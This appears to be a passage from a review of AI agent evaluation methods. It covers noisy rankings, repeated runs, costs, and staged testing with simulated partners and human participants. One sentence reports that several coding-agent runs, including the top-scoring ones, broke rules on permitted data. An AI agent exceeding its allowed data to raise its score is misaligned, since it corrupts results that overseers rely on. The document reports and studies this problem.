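Some apparent reversals of this kind may be noise. In a test of compliance with banking rules, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) found that one model ranked first when the harness included a reviewer and last when the model had to search for the rules. But the confidence intervals of models with adjacent ranks overlapped, and the evidence that the harness affected some models more than others fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

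Small samples are a problem even when nothing about the agent changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a new agent that leads by two points after a single run may not be better.

A single long task can be noisier still. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested six pairings of an agent program with a model, 52 times each. If they had compared two pairings after three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliable comparisons of the agent programs would take about 39 to 113 runs each. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest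 scores, broke the rules about which data the agent could use.

Realistic tests can still give stable rankings when agents differ enough. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on tasks of speeding up software. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and any two rounds ranked 25 or 26 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order. The pairs whose order changed had similar scores.

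Results on short tasks tend to be more repeatable. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested how well language models use software tools and found that scores hardly changed between random seeds when each task took one turn. When tasks took several turns, scores deviated by up to about 3%, because small early differences can build up. Small tests can also have faulty graders and lucky runs, but checking the grader and repeating the runs takes much less time.

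### From diagnostic tasks to people

Researchers can work in stages to use each kind of test for what it does well. They begin with diagnostic tasks, test the remaining methods with varied simulated partners, and then study only the best few with people.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tasks | Programs with a known bug or without a necessary ability | Whether the abilities are enough in a real task | Under $6 for DQN on the Behaviour Suite in 2019 |
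| Varied simulated partners | Methods that do badly with every kind of partner | Which of the remaining methods people would do best with | Under 2 cents per task for one cheap simulated customer, plus the cost of the agent |
| People | A clearly worse finalist, for the people and tasks in the study | How other people or other uses would turn out | About 58 hours of participants' time per agent in the example below |

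Distinguishing an agent that succeeds with 65% of customers from one that succeeds with 55% takes about 373 conversations per agent, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four conversations, so testing one agent would take about 58 hours of participants' time. Testing ten candidates would take over 580 hours, while testing two finalists would take about 117. If human judges also have to compare the results, as in BASALT, the evaluation takes even more human time.

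The saving is worthwhile only if the earlier stages keep the best method. On Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, people did best with hidden-utility self-play. A researcher who ranked the methods using either *ZSC-Eval*'s human proxy or its self-play partners, and sent only the top two to a study with people, would have eliminated it. It came first with the third set of simulated partners, so a researcher who tried all three and dropped only the methods that did badly with every one would have kept it. That rule would still have removed the agents trained by ordinary self-play, which came last with every kind of partner.

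In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour for agents that act on someone's behalf, such as a travel agent that needs approval before it buys a ticket. Each human role can be played by a real person, a replay of recorded human decisions, a script or another agent. A replay preserves what someone did but can't show how that person would have responded to something new. Another agent can respond to anything, but if it always cooperates, the agent under test looks more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to check their stand-ins against people or to report how much the conclusions change with a different stand-in. They also want real people to be able to correct the stand-ins and review important decisions, though not in every run. The paper has no trial results, so it doesn't show how often this procedure would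 pick the right agent.

A study with people can also supply new diagnostic tasks. For example, a researcher can save the position in Overcooked where plates on the counters confused trained agents and test every later agent from there, as Knott and colleagues did with similar situations. Each test is quick and doesn't require another person to rediscover the failure.
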